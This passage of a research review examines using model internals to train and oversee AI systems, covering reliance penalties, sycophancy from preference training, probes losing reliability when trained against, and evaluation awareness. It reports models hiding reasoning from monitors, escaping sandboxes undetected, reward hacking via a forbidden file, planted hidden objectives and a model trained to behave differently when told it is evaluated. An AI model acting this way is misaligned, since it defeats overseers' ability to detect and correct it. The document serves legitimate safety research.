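$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{R}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \omega(\theta) \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\omega$ measures how much the output depends on the cue, and $\varepsilon$ is the most dependence the developer will accept. In practice, training minimizes $\mathcal{R}(\theta) + \lambda\,\omega(\theta)$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The measure of dependence is an average of squares:

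$$\omega(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nu(z, v)^2\big]$$

$z$ is the activation, $v$ is the cue's direction, and $\nu$ estimates how strongly the output $s(z)$ responds to that direction. Squaring keeps positive and negative effects from canceling out. Fel and colleagues tried seven formulas for $\nu$, including these three:

- **Gradient** is $\nabla s(z) \cdot v$, the change in output for a tiny step along the cue's direction.
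- **Gradient × Input** multiplies that gradient by $z \cdot v$, the amount of the cue in the activation.
- **Shuffle** is the change in output when the activation takes its cue value from another example. This is patching, used as a training signal.

On ambiguous biographies, any model that computes $w_s s + w_c c$ with $w_s + w_c = 2$ gives the same outputs as Models A and B, and so has the same task loss. The gradient penalty is $w_c^2$, which is 2.56 for Model A, 0.16 for Model B and 0 for a model that computes $2s$. Adding the penalty therefore favors the last model, which uses only profession and classifies female professors correctly even though it never trained on one.

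Ross and colleagues had already penalized gradients in 2017, but they used the gradient of the loss instead of the gradient of the output. Fel and colleagues point out that, in the linear case, this penalty equals the squared weight on the cue multiplied by the task loss, so it falls to zero once a model fits the training data perfectly, even if the model relies only on the cue.

### Finding the right direction

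The penalty requires a direction that represents the cue and not the intended feature. Ambiguous biographies can't provide one because their average difference between male and female subjects is also their average difference between professors and nurses, so it points equally along $s$ and $c$. A penalty along that direction is $(w_s + w_c)^2/2$, which is 2 for both models. Finding the direction for gender alone requires examples in which gender varies independently of profession.

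Even with such examples, the direction that best detects a cue can be the wrong one to penalize. Suppose an activation has two components, $x_1 = c + n$ and $x_2 = n$, where $c$ is the cue and $n$ is unrelated noise. The best probe computes $x_1 - x_2$, which cancels the noise and leaves $c$. But a model that outputs $x_1 + x_2$ has zero gradient along the probe's direction, so it would incur no penalty, even though its output changes by 2 when $c$ goes from −1 to +1.

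The right direction here is $x_1$, because the activation moves along it when the cue changes. Fel and colleagues estimate it by subtracting the average activation without the cue from the average with it, keeping other properties balanced. In one comparison on Waterbirds, the dataset in which backgrounds predict the type of bird, worst-group accuracy was about 90% with this direction and about 80% with a probe's direction.

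### Penalizing reliance or removing the concept

Erasure methods remove the cue from the activations, while a reliance penalty only discourages the model from basing its output on the cue. Fel and colleagues note that a model may need a concept for legitimate purposes. For example, it has to recognize that a request is harmful in order to refuse it. Leaving the concept in place also lets an overseer keep reading it with a probe.

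In a comparison of the penalties and the erasure methods on Waterbirds, the image network was frozen so that only the final classifier could learn. Both brought worst-group accuracy close to that of a classifier trained on balanced data. The original background probe worked as well as before with the penalties, but its accuracy fell nearly to chance with the erasure methods.

*Concept ablation fine-tuning* removes the cue's direction from the activations while the model trains. Fel and colleagues show that in a linear model, the weight on a removed direction gets no gradient, so it keeps its starting value. If we trained Model A with $c$ ablated, the weight on $s$ would rise from 0.4 to 2, but the weight on $c$ would stay at 1.6. Restoring $c$ afterward would give $2s + 1.6c$, which classifies a female professor correctly but still depends heavily on gender. So in this simple case, ablation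 can keep the model from learning to rely on a cue during fine-tuning, but it doesn't remove any reliance the model already has. SHIFT avoids this problem by keeping the unwanted features at zero after training.

Neel Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, says that concept ablation "seems to somewhat work" and suggests this is because training tends to produce the solution that is easiest to learn. If the task has a good solution that doesn't use the cue, the intervention only has to make that solution easier to learn than the unwanted one.

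A penalty can also apply to only some inputs. Fel and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize golf balls by the tee when one was visible and by the ball otherwise. On pictures with a tee, hiding the tee lowered the "golf ball" score by about 27%, while hiding the ball lowered it by about 7%.

### Birds whose background always matches

For their main test on images, Fel and colleagues built a version of Waterbirds in which all 2,066 training pictures showed landbirds on land or waterbirds on water. They knew in advance that the cue was the background, and they could change it freely. To find the cue's direction, they showed each of 64 birds on both backgrounds, without using labels for the type of bird.

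Ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%. Applying the penalty to the last layer while training the whole network raised this to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the formula. So the penalty can determine what a model relies on when the training labels leave that choice completely open.

The 64 pairs make this task much easier than the one an overseer faces when the cues are unknown. Changing the background doesn't change the bird, so anyone who knew the label of one picture in a pair could have labeled the other and added both to the training data. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that the setting is deliberately simple and that other methods, such as separating the bird from its background, could fix the classifier too.

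### Chest drains and an AI that looks for cues

The X-ray experiment required less knowledge of the cue. In the 1,152 training images, every patient with a collapsed lung had a chest drain and no other patient did. On the worst group, an ordinary classifier scored 33.3% and one trained on balanced data scored 56.0%.

Fel and colleagues trained an SAE with 12,288 features on the activations of a medical image network and kept the 120 features most closely associated with the diagnosis. For each feature, they showed Claude Opus 5.5 five X-rays with the active areas highlighted and asked it to rate how likely the feature was to be a spurious cue. In one of two prompts, they told Claude that every patient with a collapsed lung in the training data had a drain. With the other prompt, which didn't mention drains, Claude picked out 38 features, including some for drains, heart-monitor leads, printed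 text and the edges of the image.

The researchers then used the selected features to sort X-rays by how strongly each one showed the cues. They used the difference between the two ends of this ranking to calculate a set of directions to penalize. Several of the formulas produced classifiers that matched or beat the one trained on balanced data.

Beating 56.0% is a modest achievement, and each group in the test had only 25 patients, so a single patient changed a group's accuracy by four percentage points. The experiment also used more knowledge of the cue than is apparent from the prompt. The 600 X-rays used to find the directions came from a set that the researchers had balanced using drain labels. They also chose the penalty's settings by measuring worst-group accuracy on 100 other patients, which requires knowing who had a drain. And although the second prompt didn't mention drains, it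 listed medical devices and image borders as possible spurious cues. An overseer with none of this information might do considerably worse.

### Sycophancy that no single example shows

Preference training can teach a model a bad habit even when the data look harmless. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model abandons a correct answer to a multiple-choice question when the user objects. For the open model OLMo-3-7B, this rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

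The researchers found no pair in which the preferred answer gave in to a user who was wrong. But in about half of the data, the preferred answers all came from one large model and the rejected answers from a small one, and the large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic. A chatbot trained on these pairs alone had a sycophancy rate of 35%. Reversing the labels, so that the small model's answers were preferred, lowered the rate to 0.6%. The chatbot seems to have learned a general difference between the two models that isn't visible in any one pair. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious pairs had little effect.

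Fel and colleagues tried to keep the benefits of this training without the sycophancy. They collected 4,706 conversations in which the model had either given in or kept its correct answer, and used the difference in average activations between the two groups as the cue's direction. Then they ran DPO on the same kind of data, with a penalty on how much the model's preference between two answers depended on that direction.

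With the Gradient × Input penalty, sycophancy stayed close to its level before DPO, and the model kept almost all of its gains on six benchmarks. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. The result for the largest model is less certain because DPO had made it only slightly more sycophantic.

Several other methods did much worse. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues, 2026) describes data filtering, changes to the reward and *inoculation prompting* as ways to keep a model from learning an unwanted concept. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction that calls for the bad behavior during training, then removes it afterward. In Fel and colleagues' tests, these three methods reduced sycophancy only by making the model learn less overall, much as a lower learning rate would. The Shuffle penalty also did poorly. Shifting the activations toward sycophancy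 during training worked better, though not as well as Gradient × Input.

The sycophancy test included only questions that the model had first answered correctly, so a model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score. Before using this method on a chatbot, we'd want to know whether a model trained this way still accepts corrections when the user is right.

### When training spoils the check

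Using a check in training can make it less reliable. If a probe's score falls during training, the model may have stopped relying on the cue, or it may still rely on the cue in a way the probe no longer detects.

Some researchers therefore think developers should keep internal checks out of training and save them for testing finished models. Goodfire's *intentional design* set out plans to guide training with interpretability, and a critic replied in *goodfire and training on interpretability* that training against any such technique eventually degrades it. Nanda regards the loss of an independent test as the strongest objection to this kind of training but thinks researchers should measure how serious the loss is. Nanda also doubts that internal checks are reliable enough yet to serve as that test. One commenter answered that AI companies tend to assume a useful method is safe until someone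 proves otherwise, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

Fel and colleagues found that three things can happen to a concept under this kind of training:

- **It can move.** When they penalized a fixed direction on Waterbirds, the network began to represent the background along a different one. Recalculating the direction during training helped.
- **It can disappear from a layer.** Gradient × Input is a product, so training can reduce it either by making the output ignore the background or by no longer encoding the background. In the last layer of the bird classifier, neither the original probe nor a new nonlinear one could find the background afterward.
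- **It can remain in a form that linear probes can't read.** After one erasure method, a new linear probe had an AUROC of 0.59, close to guessing, while a nonlinear one scored above 0.98. Linear probes worked again two layers later.

A probe that stops detecting a concept is poor evidence that the model no longer encodes it. Fel and colleagues recommend trying a new linear probe, then a nonlinear one, then probes on other layers. The last resort is a separate model that reads the inputs or outputs, though it can't show what the original model still encodes.

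In the language-model experiments, a new linear probe was usually enough. After the sycophancy penalty, the original direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but a new probe had a perfect AUROC.

The damage to the original probe depended heavily on how its score was used in training. In reinforcement learning, developers can treat the score as a fixed number and subtract it from the model's reward. Training then lowers the score by changing what the model writes. If they also let the gradient pass through the score, training can lower it by changing the model's activations without changing the text.

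Fel and colleagues compared the two in an arithmetic game with a forbidden file that contained the target number. Under ordinary training, a model with 9 billion parameters went from opening the file in about 15% of attempts to opening it every time. With a penalty on the probe's score, the model almost never opened the file and solved 96–98% of the problems without it. These solutions may still depend on a shortcut, because the target was always the lowest number in a range given in the prompt, and the researchers counted using that pattern as honest.

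They also trained two models not to give harmful answers. The table shows how well the original probes worked before and after each experiment:

| What the probe detects | Before | After, with gradient through the score | After, without it | New linear probe, with gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the forbidden file (balanced accuracy) | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmful answers (AUROC) | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.84–0.86 |

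The harmfulness experiment was based on *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon et al., 2026), which let the gradient pass through the probes. When the probes stayed fixed, the penalty fell to zero but the models still complied with many harmful requests. Updating the probes after every training step did change the models' behavior. New linear probes then detected harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.85–0.90, about the same as before training, and dishonesty with an AUROC of 0.98–0.99.

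Libon and colleagues conclude that training against probes needn't prevent later monitoring. The last column of the table fits that conclusion, but the original probes can become misleading. In a longer run by Fel and colleagues, the original probe's AUROC fell to 0.30, so it usually rated harmful answers as less harmful than safe ones, while a new probe scored at least 0.83.

Nanda worries that updating a probe regularly will eventually produce models that are hard to probe at all. Libon and colleagues' results with linear probes don't support this so far. But in a small artificial network, Fel and colleagues found that after very frequent updates, only a nonlinear probe could detect a concept, though the model still relied on that concept as much as before.

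Training against a probe can produce strange behavior even when the probe keeps working. One of Libon and colleagues' models answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas, and explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses to harmful prompts. Fel and colleagues avoided damaging the probe by taking its score from a frozen copy of the model, but after long training their models produced rambling moral lectures and answered only 40% and 58% of safe test questions.

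### Cues without names and models at the frontier

Nobody has yet shown that this kind of training works on an unidentified cue. The experiments on birds and sycophancy started with a known cue and examples of it. The X-ray experiment came closest to testing an unknown cue, but it relied on drain labels to select images and settings.

Unknown cues are also a problem for monitoring. An overseer needs examples labeled for the cue to train a new probe, or even to discover that the old one has failed. These examples are easy to collect for chest drains. But if an AI system found a cue that nobody could clearly describe, people might have no reliable way to label new examples.

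The largest model in these experiments had 32 billion parameters, and many of the harmfulness results come from a single training run per setting. Fel and colleagues say it is unclear whether concepts would stay as easy to monitor in frontier models, which train for much longer. They also warn that models might get around a penalty in ways their experiments did not reveal.

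## What an overseer can conclude from an internal check

After training a model not to rely on a cue, developers still have to decide whether to trust it. Samuel Marks, who posed the problem of behaviorally identical classifiers that SHIFT was meant to solve, has argued that they should base this decision on the model's internals. Marks calls this *cognition-based oversight*, which means judging a model by whether it computes its answers in the intended way.

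### The case for judging the computation

Developers would like to argue that a model is safe because it scored well in training and only good models score that well. Marks thinks this argument fails because the scores mostly reflect what human evaluators approve of, and bad models can win approval too. In Marks's hypothetical examples, a model tampers with a vault's camera instead of stopping a thief, or writes secure code when it expects a close audit and hides flaws in the code when it doesn't.

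Most proposals for overseeing advanced models have models produce different outputs and help people judge which is better, for example by having the models debate. Marks assumes instead that people can't tell a good model from a bad one by their outputs, which leaves only the computation to examine. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, because the outputs of real good and bad models usually differ somewhere. The difficulty is noticing the difference or knowing which output is right.

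Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, liked the research but objected when Marks described it as *scalable oversight*. That term usually means helping people judge what a model did on a particular occasion. Marks was trying to judge the model itself, including how it would behave on occasions nobody has examined, and Shlegeris pointed out that a method for doing this would solve the whole safety problem. Better judgments of each output would help an overseer when a model's current outputs are bad in ways people can't see, but no judgment of current outputs will reveal the problem if those outputs are fine and the model will misbehave only in some rare or future situation.

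Marks accepted the point about terminology but described two ways that judging models can help people judge outputs. Researchers could build a detector for one kind of bad behavior, such as tampering with measurements, and run it on every output. An internal check could also help a reviewer decide where to look. If the check shows that a model's plan depended on one camera in a slightly odd way, the reviewer can look for ways the plan might tamper with that camera, and may find one they would otherwise have missed. They don't have to trust the check, because they can confirm the tampering themselves.

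### True, or believed by smart people

Marks also described a case where this approach would probably fail. Suppose a truth classifier labels statements by whether they are true, as far as a very capable model can tell, and a belief classifier labels them by whether a smart person would think they are true. Both give the same label to "Paris is the capital of France", but they may give different labels to a claim that no input can make a certain long program do something harmful.

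Marks expects SHIFT to work mostly fine here until someone has to label the features. A feature for female names is easy to recognize. It is harder to tell a feature for "true" from one for "smart people think this is true", because the overseer needs to know which statements are true in cases where the two differ, and they wanted help because they couldn't judge such statements.

Labeling might even favor the wrong feature. A smart person would find that a belief feature matched the label "true" perfectly, because it activates on statements that look true to a smart person. A truth feature would seem like a less reliable version of the same feature, because it would activate on some statements that look false and not on some that look true.

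Marks proposes studying what a feature does in circuits as well as which inputs activate it. We might expect a belief feature to depend on features that represent people and what they know. A commenter said it would be a warning sign if a classifier used the questioner's intelligence to decide what to answer, and not just how to phrase it. *Sparse Feature Circuits* made a start by automatically collecting thousands of circuits, though Marks describes that part as rough.

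Several circuits can explain one behavior, and this approach has another problem too. A language model learns about the world mostly from what people write, and agreement among experts is good evidence that something is true. It might therefore be reasonable for the truth classifier to use features for what people believe, so finding them in its circuit would be weak evidence that it reaches right answers for the wrong reasons. The overseer would need to know what the classifier does when those features conflict with the other evidence.

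Marks's other proposal is to work on problems where the unwanted cue is easier to recognize. A classifier that predicts whether a camera will show a diamond has to depend on the camera for every input, while one that predicts whether the diamond is still there doesn't have to depend on it as much. A person can also recognize a camera feature much more easily than a belief feature. ARC thinks its approach to detecting tampering may also catch models that behave well until they have a chance to misbehave.

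This contrast may not be as clear as Marks hopes. In the vault problem, the classifiers have access to the sensor readings, and a good classifier should use them when nobody has tampered with anything. Both classifiers might then depend on the camera, and the overseer would have to compare how much each depends on it, as with gender in Models A and B.

### A theorem about behavior, and what it implies for internals

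The case for looking inside models got a formal argument from Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. An evaluation $E$ exposes a model to a limited set of interactions $\mathcal{H}_E$, out of all possible interactions $\mathcal{H}$. Each hypothesis $\theta$ about what the model is really like comes with a policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid h, z)$. This is the probability that the model takes action $a$ after interaction $h$, given any signal $z$ that it is being evaluated. The theorem has three assumptions:

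- The evaluator sees the model's behavior only on $\mathcal{H}_E$.
- The possible policies include some that depend on $z$.
- There are two hypotheses whose policies agree everywhere on $\mathcal{H}_E$ but differ somewhere outside it.

Therefore, no test of behavior in $E$ can distinguish those two hypotheses. The probability of any record of the evaluation is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's choices and the model's choices. If the two policies agree at every step, each record is as likely under one as under the other, so collecting more records of the same kind doesn't help.

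The theorem is correct, but its conclusion is very close to its third assumption. The theorem also doesn't require evaluation awareness, since models A and B agree on all male professors and female nurses and differ elsewhere, and neither can detect a test. Evaluation awareness matters because it gives us a reason to expect such pairs among capable models, and because adding tests may not help if the model can recognize the new ones too.

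Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that have to cross lava by a bridge. The bridge always has guardrails in the evaluation, but only half the time in deployment. A robust agent always takes the safe path, while a conditional agent takes a risky shortcut when there are no guardrails. Over 100,000 evaluation runs, the robust agent failed 0.009% of the time and the conditional agent 0.008%. In deployment, the robust agent failed 0.024% of the time and the conditional agent 48.4%.

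A second result limits how differently a model can behave in the two settings:

$$V \le \sqrt{2\, I(Z;R)}$$

$V$ is the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any set of actions. $I(Z;R)$ measures how much the model's observations $Z$ reveal about which setting $R$ it is in. If they reveal nothing, the model must behave the same way in both. In the lava example, if guardrails are the only difference between the settings, the observations carry 0.22 nats of information (0.69 would identify the setting with certainty). The failure rates could then differ by at most 66 percentage points, and the actual difference was 48. The limit is too loose to rule out rare disasters, because even 0.005 nats allows a difference of 10 percentage points.

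To show that real models can satisfy the assumptions, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama 3.2 3B to output "refuse" when the system prompt announced an evaluation and "comply" when it announced deployment. The trained model did this perfectly on new user prompts. When the announcements were reworded, it gave the intended label in only 15.9% of cases and no valid label in two-thirds of cases. The experiment shows that a small language model can learn this behavior from direct training. It is poor evidence that ordinary training produces the behavior, because every training example stated which setting called for which label.

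The paper argues that recording internal states along with outputs could distinguish models that behave alike. This is possible when the internal states differ, but a difference doesn't show which model is good, because even two good models trained from different random starts would have different activations.

Recording activations may not solve the problem either. Models A and B have the same activations and outputs on ambiguous biographies, so the proof still holds when the record includes activations. An overseer has to do something more, such as patching $c$ to see how it affects the later layers, or reading the weights on $s$ and $c$. The weights determine a model's output for every input, so an overseer who has them has complete information about its behavior. But it is difficult to work out what the weights imply, and ARC's example of prime numbers shows why there may be no efficient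 way to do so.

Santos-Grueiro concludes that interpretability is necessary for verifying alignment. The theorem doesn't show this, because developers could also weaken its assumptions by testing more kinds of interactions or making tests harder to distinguish from real use.

### Evidence that other people will act on

An overseer may have to persuade a company to withdraw a profitable model. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from internals alone is unlikely to be enough to do this. Suppose researchers train an add-on that honestly reports the consequences of a model's actions. The add-on reports that an action would be disastrous in a way that is unlikely to be accidental, but people can't see why, even after an explanation. According to the post, this probably wouldn't trigger a strong response, however good the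 theory and experiments behind the method. The post makes the same argument about a deception probe whose output rises when researchers give a model a fake chance to escape.

This is a prediction about people that the post doesn't test. The experiment by Adebayo and colleagues gives it some support, since heatmaps did little to put people off a flawed dog-breed classifier.

The post and the theorem can both be right. Good behavior on a fixed set of tests may leave serious doubt about a model, and most people may still want to see bad behavior before they act. An internal check can help by suggesting a new test. If patching shows that a biography classifier relies on gender, the overseer can change "he" to "she" in a professor's biography and show that the answer becomes "nurse", which people can recognize as a problem without understanding patching.

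Redwood Research recommends using internal methods in this way, but cautions that a hard enough search might make any model look bad. Internal evidence can also help interpret bad behavior. If an AI system undermines a research project, for example, its activations might help show whether this was a mistake. Some uses don't require convincing skeptics. Staff who believe the evidence can take more precautions, and a company could commit in advance, perhaps by contract, to act if a particular detector raises an alarm.

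Some actions may also be so subtle that people can't understand what is wrong with them even with the best available help. According to the post, a misaligned system could then do harm without leaving any evidence that would persuade people. Marks's approach would also be most valuable in these cases, so the two arguments conflict most in the cases with the highest stakes.

### Audits of models with planted faults

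Researchers can test internal methods by deliberately giving a model a fault and asking people who don't know what the fault is to find it. In 2025, Marks and other Anthropic researchers trained a language model with a hidden objective of exploiting the biases of reward models, such as a preference for certain irrelevant details. Four teams then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send prompts and read the replies, did not.

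The result shows that more access can help an auditor a great deal, but not how much of the benefit came from access to the model's internals. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but they also searched the training data and tried to provoke revealing behavior. There were only four teams, so differences in skill or luck could also have affected the outcome.

A later method from Anthropic deals with part of this problem. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to turn an activation into a written description and another copy to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewarded both copies for an accurate reconstruction. In a benchmark that required AI agents to investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with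 this tool did better than the baselines and could succeed even without access to that model's training data.

The descriptions are much easier to read than a list of SAE features, but the training doesn't directly reward them for being true. They can also leave things out. If most nurses in the training text are women, the word "nurse" already helps the second copy reconstruct the part of an activation that encodes gender, so mentioning gender in the description improves the reconstruction less. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods.

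A fault that arises by accident may be harder to find than a planted one, because nobody designed it to have a single clear description. Tests with planted faults also cannot show that a model has no faults when an auditor finds none.

### Internal checks on models that behave well

In 2026, Anthropic began regularly reporting internal checks in its *system cards*, the documents that describe a new model and its safety tests. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, found features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", and used gradients to estimate which ones affected the output. The notes in *Section 4b* describe an automated system that periodically sampled transcripts from training and monitored them using features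 for concepts such as deception and reward hacking.

These checks have been most informative about *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the activations indicated that the model recognized a test but its text didn't mention one. Good behavior in such cases might have the wrong cause, and a model that behaves well because it recognizes a test may behave differently in use.

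Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on an automated audit of behavior. It also had an investigator with interpretability tools review the audit transcripts of several models, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more for evaluation awareness means that an internal sign of it was connected to a specific choice the model made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives these figures:

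| Model | Transcripts that scored 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema objects that the card for Mythos 5.2 gives almost no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behavior. Without one, readers can't tell how far to discount the good results. A score of 6 could mean that the model refused a harmful request only because it recognized a test, or that it made a harmless choice, such as pointing out that the files looked artificial. An obvious next step would be to suppress the internal signs of awareness, run the same tests and count how often the model misbehaves. Even that would be hard to interpret if the suppression also made the model less capable.

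Internal checks are only one part of Anthropic's case that its models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found. Anthropic bases this on its experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to produce bad models, the details of the actual training, and an assessment of the finished models, which includes internal checks. It argues separately that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm if this conclusion were wrong. It lists as one limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

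### Why behavior and written reasoning have become weaker evidence

Overseers have usually monitored AI agents by reading their actions and written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that this method is getting less reliable. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to map how oversight might weaken. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

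Models can now solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, which leaves a monitor that reads written reasoning with nothing to check. AISI measured this with mathematics problems rated by how long a strong competition student would need. According to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes with no written steps, while the best earlier model in the tests managed about 6 minutes.

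Recent models are also better at leaving something out of their reasoning when told to, though they have difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the results don't show how often it happens in normal use.

In another test, AISI told models to escape from simulated *sandboxes*, which restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% overall. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions. 凤凰网 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful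 but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

Test results are also harder to interpret because a model may recognize the test. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

These findings have changed what interpretability researchers work on. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how neural networks work, but now concentrates on research that could improve safety within about 18 months, including monitors that read activations directly. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) describe a technique that might help. It identifies the concepts a model is ready to put into words at a given point, including some that never appear in its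 output. However, they think a much larger amount of automatic processing underlies these concepts, and a monitor based on them could miss it.

Simpler monitors may work for particular problems. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear signal in models' activations when they cheat to get a higher reward, and probes that can detect it in real time. Such a probe doesn't have to identify the cause of the cheating, because after an alarm someone can read the transcript and see whether the agent cheated. This works less well if the cheating is too subtle for the reader to recognize.

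### Even tiny models are hard to explain fully

An overseer can raise an alarm based on one reliable signal, but guaranteeing that a model has no dangerous behavior requires accounting for everything it might do. ARC's *AlgZoo* shows how far researchers are from being able to do that. It is a collection of neural networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. Pythia-70M, a small language model, has about 50,000 times as many parameters as the largest of them.

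By ARC's demanding standard, an explanation should let someone deduce a model's accuracy from its weights, without running the model on examples. ARC met this standard for a 10-parameter network that compares two numbers. The researchers worked through the cases in which the network behaves differently and deduced an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. They think they more or less understand a 32-parameter network.

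Despite a lot of work, the researchers haven't fully explained the next network, which has 432 parameters and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. They worked out what 5 of its 16 neurons do. Some track the largest number so far, and others track the largest number with one position left out. This is a sensible way to do the task. In the list 3, 9, 7, leaving out the 9 makes 7 the largest, so 7 must be second-largest overall. The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate. But most of the other neurons in the trained network are more densely connected, and the researchers couldn't match them to parts of the hand-built one.

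ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by testing it on random examples. So for now, even for a network this small, testing a model's behavior is a better way to learn its accuracy than studying its internals.

An overseer can measure the effect of changing one property without explaining the rest of the network, so narrow checks can still be useful. The unexplained parts matter when the overseer claims that something is absent. For example, the claim that a model has no hidden objective covers every part of the network, including the parts nobody understands.

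### What different decisions would require

Lee and colleagues argue that an interpretation should count as an evaluation of a model only if it is falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. This means that a targeted test could prove it wrong, repeating the work gives the same result, and it predicts behavior that nobody has seen yet. These are good standards, but how strictly to apply them depends on the decision.

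Suppose 1 in 10,000 transcripts contains serious cheating, and a probe flags 90% of those but also 1% of the innocent ones. Out of a million transcripts, it would flag 90 with serious cheating and 9,999 innocent ones. A reviewer could then find most of the cheating by reading about 10,000 transcripts instead of a million. But the flags would be a poor basis for punishing or blocking anything automatically, since more than 99% of them would be false. The probe would also miss 10 transcripts with serious cheating, so the absence of flags wouldn't show that a model never cheats.

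The table sets out the evidence an overseer would need for four decisions:

| Use of the check | Evidence needed from inside the model | Evidence needed from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting closer scrutiny | A signal that ranks bad cases above ordinary ones often enough to save reviewers time. A correlation is enough. | A reviewer who can recognize the problem after an alarm |
| Choosing between models that behave alike | A larger effect on one model's output from changing the unwanted property, repeated with new examples and more than one method | Agreement on which property is unwanted, and success in choosing correctly between models with planted faults |
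| Blocking deployment | A specific, repeatable finding about what causes the dangerous behavior, with a record of how hard researchers had to search for it | A demonstration that people outside the research team can understand, or a commitment made in advance to act on the internal evidence |
| Certifying safety | An account of everything in the model that could cause serious harm, including on inputs nobody has tested | Proof that the account is complete, or safeguards that would still work if it were wrong |
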